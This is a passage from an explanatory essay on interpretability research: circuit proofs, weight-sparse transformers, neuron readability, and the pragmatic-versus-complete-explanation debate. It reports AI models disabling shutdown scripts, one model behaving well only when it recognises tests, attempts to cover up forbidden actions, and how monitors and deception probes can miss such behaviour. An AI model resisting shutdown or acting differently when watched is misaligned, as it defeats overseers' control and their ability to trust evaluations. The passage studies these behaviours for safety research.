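The right answer therefore never loses points. A wrong answer moves at least one object to the wrong position, so it loses points whenever the neuron for that move is on. The matrices determine the weights that produce this scoring, and the sets describe when each neuron is off.

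This account also solved the older puzzle of why networks learn one type of four-by-four matrix much more often than another. A complete circuit for the common type needs at least 25 neurons, while one for the rare type needs at least 100.

To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a compact proof of the network's accuracy. In an ideal version of the network, an answer's score depends only on how it differs from the right one, so checking one pair of rearrangements covers all 14,400. The proof then has to allow for the differences between the ideal network and the real one. They trained 100 networks:

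| Basis of the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trying every pair | 100% |
| Sets of rearrangements alone | 0% |
| Combined account, all 100 networks | 50.4% |
| Combined account, the 55 networks that fit it | 91.7% |

The combined account took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and gave no guarantee for roughly half. The researchers found that many of the networks where it failed lacked some of the required neurons or had inconsistent weights. They identified these exceptions after seeing the results, so the figure of 91.7% somewhat overstates the result, and 45 out of 100 is a fairer measure of what the proofs established.

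All the networks had the properties that the two earlier accounts described, so those properties weren't enough to show that a network had been understood. Interventions hadn't exposed this problem. Stander's team had used a series of them to support their account, but when Wu's team repeated them on a network that the account could not fit, the results still seemed to support it. The guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the account, though, because the sets of rearrangements are real and the combined account uses them.

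### Language models with very few connections

Language models are hard to explain because their task has no simple formula and each neuron usually has thousands of connections. To ease the second problem, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

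They wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as choosing a single or a double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was held at its average activation. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes (neurons, attention channels and the places where they read and write) and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines which mark the model writes.

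Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, then checks whether the average is above a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model leave out the second bracket. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a mistake that nobody had noticed is better evidence for the explanation than a good score on the original examples.

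But these accounts are complete only for very small targets. The team chose three tasks because they looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took a researcher about a day per task. The simplified diagram of the bracket circuit has 7 nodes and 4 connections, but it leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. Even the parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation uses only 9 of them, so the other 32 presumably matter for something else.

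*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looked at single weights instead of circuits and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, unlike those in ordinary models. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates Gao's main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't match the model's real computations. Gao's team had already warned that holding the rest of the network at its average is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would require something like causal scrubbing.

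Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the team had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect sparse models to match the best ordinary ones. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations. Changing the type of quotation mark in the sparse model also changed what the ordinary model wrote, but this was a preliminary result on a four-layer model.

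### Are ordinary neurons already readable?

In October 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Single neurons often seem to mix unrelated concepts, which Cammarata attributes mostly to neurons gradually extending one idea. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

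In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, each neuron's positive and negative activations were counted separately. About 90% had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata also improved the design of InceptionV1, an old image classifier whose last layer had seemed almost unreadable, and retrained it at the same size on the same data. In the retrained model, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

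A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested these ideas more precisely on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. In the range where a neuron fires strongly, simulating it from its description repaired 73% of the damage from removing it.

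However, the 73% figure concerns one neuron at a time. It doesn't show that the model would still work if descriptions replaced all of its neurons at once, as EleutherAI tried to do with sparse-autoencoder features.

Independent work supports part of Goodfire's case. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons are related to the fact.

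The number of neurons makes a complete explanation very difficult. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. Even if every one of those neurons had a clear label, nobody could read 286,000 labels for each token and see why the model produced it. The explanation would also have to include how the neurons affect one another.

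Another criticism concerns the choice of text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that an explanation should predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations better than reading the prompt would. The tests it suggests include nonsense text, malicious prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. This is a fair demand, because a neuron's description might be accurate on ordinary web pages but wrong on the inputs people worry about.

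### Why the small cases are easier

Being small makes a network easier to explain, but it isn't enough. *AlgZoo*, from the AI safety research organisation ARC, is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters that learned simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. A model with 432 parameters is still not fully understood, despite substantial effort. Yet the first modular-addition network has more than 200,000 parameters. The difference is partly due to ARC's demanding standard for full understanding, but the addition network is also extremely repetitive. Hundreds of its neurons do the same thing with different angles, so one formula describes them all.

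The arithmetic tasks also have exact answers and an established mathematical theory. Researchers knew to look for waves and matrices because mathematicians already used them to describe groups. There is no comparable theory of what a portrait or a paragraph should look like, so researchers have to work out what the task is and what algorithm the network uses at the same time.

A computer can also try all 14,400 pairs of inputs from $S_5$ in about two seconds, which makes it easy to discover that an explanation is wrong. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, however, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts. Researchers can only sample them or prove something about all of them at once, and the guarantees from such proofs were already loose for networks with one layer.

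Finally, the addition network needed to memorise almost nothing. During training, a penalty on large weights gradually removed the pairs it had memorised and left the general rule. A language model has to store a vast number of separate facts, such as who wrote which book, that no rule can derive from one another. A complete account of such a model would probably have to list these facts, even if researchers understood well how the model retrieves them.

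## Should researchers still aim for complete explanations?

Neel Nanda led the study that explained how a small network adds numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. In December 2025, he and seven colleagues announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had stopped trying to explain whole networks this way. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic. Other researchers still aim for complete explanations, partly because they think some questions about a model can't be answered without them.

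### Why two teams changed direction

DeepMind's team now starts with a problem that matters for making advanced AI safe. It then picks a proxy task, which stands in for the problem and can be measured on today's models, and tries the simplest methods first.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions), where the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in them. Lindsey's team took the difference in activations between a prompt about being tested and a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They knew very little about how the model recognised tests, and they got no better results from sparse autoencoders than from this one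 subtraction.

The 8% is hard to interpret, though. Steering only partly removed the model's awareness of the test, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower if the direction also contained something related to misbehaviour. DeepMind's team doubts this second possibility, but a better account of the direction would help settle it.

The team's other evidence is its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The researchers first tried to reduce reconstruction error, but feel they learned little from this because nobody knew what a lower error would allow them to do. They learned more by trying to use the autoencoders. For example, they had expected classifiers built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. In a talk the day after the announcement, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that sparse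 autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but work less well than probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want.

Google DeepMind also lists obstacles to a full account. Autoencoder errors show no sign of disappearing, backup components make ablation experiments hard to interpret, and models designed to be readable are too expensive to compete with the best ones. The team suspects that networks contain some understandable structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Its successes came from the understandable part, and it is willing to leave the rest unexplained. It wants researchers to treat complete explanation as one bet among several and judge it by what it achieves.

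Lindsey's reasons are more about urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its words may miss more. Anthropic has also had to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. The team now favours work likely to help within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text works well enough to support monitors that Anthropic already runs. These monitors are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

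### Why others are keeping the goal

Four days after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao, first author of the weight-sparse transformers study, defended the old goal of complete explanations in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading, whereas a proper debugger reveals many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, and argues that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

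Gao thinks progress towards full understanding is measurable too. The circuit for "Mary and John" in GPT-2 had 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels, while the sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the newer work because the sparse models were built to be readable, and Gao admits that neurons picked at random from them are much harder to read than those in the chosen circuits. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests. Gao takes this to mean that there is plenty of room to improve, but the methods would also score zero if full understanding were impossible.

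Another defence of aiming for complete explanations is that researchers can't always predict how a discovery will be useful. A commenter on DeepMind's post pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. On a smaller scale, Christopher Potts notes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that interpretability's discovery of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, led to better designs for a different family of language models. DeepMind's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

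The argument that bears most directly on completeness is about behaviour that nobody has seen. Suppose a model never misbehaves on $n$ random prompts. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is

$$(1-p)^n$$

which is about 5% when $p = 3/n$. A million clean results therefore make it likely that the model fails on fewer than 3 prompts in a million. A service that answers a billion similar prompts a day could still fail 3,000 times a day, and the test gives almost no information about a behaviour that only one secret phrase sets off.

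According to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, developers can find a jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into giving forbidden help) only by trying it. If they could look inside the model, he argues, they might be able to block all jailbreaks and find out what dangerous knowledge it has. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* discusses hypothetical guarantees that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs, and raises the question of what the pragmatic approach could offer instead.

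A commenter on Gao's essay replied that such guarantees are out of reach, because answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it changes the answer, and no person can take in that much detail. Nanda, who once saw interpretability as a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, had already argued against that view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*.

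The commenter is right that the whole model matters, but ruling something out doesn't always require understanding all of it. Suppose a model does something dangerous only when an internal score $s$ reaches 4, and

$$s = g(c) + r$$

where $c$ is what researchers have explained and $r$ is the remainder. If they can prove that $g(c) \le 2$ and $|r| \le 1$ on every input, the score never reaches 4, and they needn't know what $r$ is doing. They need a limit on the remainder, which is less than an explanation of it. But if the best limit they can prove is $|r| \le 50$, the proof is worthless, even if $r$ never exceeds 1 in practice. Compact proofs had this trouble even with networks of a single layer, though a fuller explanation sometimes made the guarantee much stronger.

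*Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) proposes a target between today's explanations and complete ones. Researchers would estimate a model's loss by reasoning from its weights, without running it on samples, at least as accurately as sampling would for the same amount of computation. ARC managed this for a network with 10 parameters that picks the smaller of two numbers. With a handful of calculations, it predicted an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which would have taken tens of thousands of samples to measure. For the 432-parameter network, which looks for the second-largest of ten numbers, ARC worked out roughly what 5 of the 16 hidden units do but couldn't turn this into a competitive estimate. One use ARC has in mind is estimating the probability of very rare events, where sampling is weakest. The target is attractive because it is ambitious and easy to score, but the method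 doesn't yet work for 432 parameters and is a long way from working for a language model.

### Good results need a reason to carry over

Proxy tasks can also mislead researchers. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives more carefully.

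*No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that a researcher can train a deception probe on a few examples without understanding the model, but then has to find out whether it works in the situations that matter. The researcher still needs to understand the model, but to validate the probe rather than to use it. Researchers who report a good result on a proxy task should therefore say why they expect the same result elsewhere, and test that reason. For example, a probe meant to detect an intention to mislead should respond when the model deceives someone without using any words about lying, and should not respond during an honest conversation about liars.

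Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that a benchmark measures what a model does, while a well-tested explanation could also reveal whether it does so for a bad reason. They ask for explanations that a test could prove wrong, that hold up when the study is repeated or the inputs change, and that predict behaviour nobody has looked at yet.

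Their example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that leads to the masculine word could be detecting doctors, which would suggest bias, or men, which would not. The two explanations make the same predictions for sentences like those in the training data, but for a sentence about a woman who is a doctor, only the first predicts that the neuron will be active.

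Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, and find that none clearly meets all three standards. Many of the ratings are only "maybe", so they are a rough guide. Both camps should be able to accept the standards, because DeepMind's team counts any prediction that follows from an explanation and could fail as a proxy task, and Gao wants stricter tests of circuits. The two camps disagree mainly about how much of a network an explanation has to cover.

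*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) is less optimistic about combining the two aims. It argues that interpretability methods require more resources than methods that ignore a model's internals but must beat them on the same measures, so the research that survives is whatever performs best, whether or not it improves understanding. It claims that natural language autoencoders fail both as explanations and as tools. The many false claims in their output support the first criticism, but the second is too strong, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents equipped with these autoencoders beat the alternatives at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

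### Three tasks

How much completeness researchers need depends on the task, and on how easily they would notice a mistake.

Editing one attribute of an image doesn't require a complete explanation. A slider for smiles needs a latent direction that reliably widens the smile and leaves the rest of the face alone. The direction can be useful even if it accounts for only a tenth of the natural variation in smiles, or if nobody knows how later layers produce the mouth. Tests should cover the kinds of faces people will edit and measure unwanted changes. Users can usually see a bad edit and discard it, so an incomplete explanation does little harm.

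*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and was notified that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that the cause was confusion between two conflicting instructions. When they added that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

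This diagnosis only required explaining why the model disabled the script rather than leaving it alone, not how it does maths. The explanation still had to fit the evidence better than the alternatives. A model with a strong drive to keep running would probably have resisted shutdown at least some of the time despite the clearer instruction, so the result favours confusion, though it can't exclude a weaker drive. The same diagnosis may not hold for other models, since some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

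The researchers could stop there because the model's output included its reasons. When a model's output doesn't include them, researchers have to examine its internals. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the team used natural language autoencoders to find cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. The team supported these findings with other methods.

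To certify that a model lacks a capacity, such as the ability to help someone make a nerve agent, a developer needs a limit on what the unexplained part of the model could do, for every input and modification the certificate covers. Failing to find a relevant feature isn't enough, because the autoencoder may have missed it. Failed prompts aren't enough either, because other prompts might succeed. Further training might also bring out knowledge that no prompt reached, so a certificate for a model whose weights are public would have to cover modified copies too.

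This is the only one of the three tasks that needs a nearly complete explanation, and no current method can supply one for a large model. Until that changes, developers should report how hard they searched and which methods they used, and should not treat a failure to find something as proof that it isn't there.

### What a paper should report

Each row of the table assumes the evidence in the rows above it.

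| Claim | Minimum evidence to report |
|---|---|
| The information is present | Probe accuracy on new inputs, compared with probes on the raw input and on a copy of the model with random weights |
| The model uses it | The effect of changing it within its normal range, compared with random changes of the same size |
| The explanation is sufficient on the inputs tested | The model's behaviour when the explained parts stay fixed and everything else varies, with the spread across inputs as well as the average |
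| It is complete for a task | The exact target and tolerance; a search for backups and for rival explanations; results with several kinds of ablation and on unfamiliar inputs |
| It is complete for the model | The same for everything the model can do, a limit on the effects of the remainder for all inputs, and correct predictions of what further training will change |
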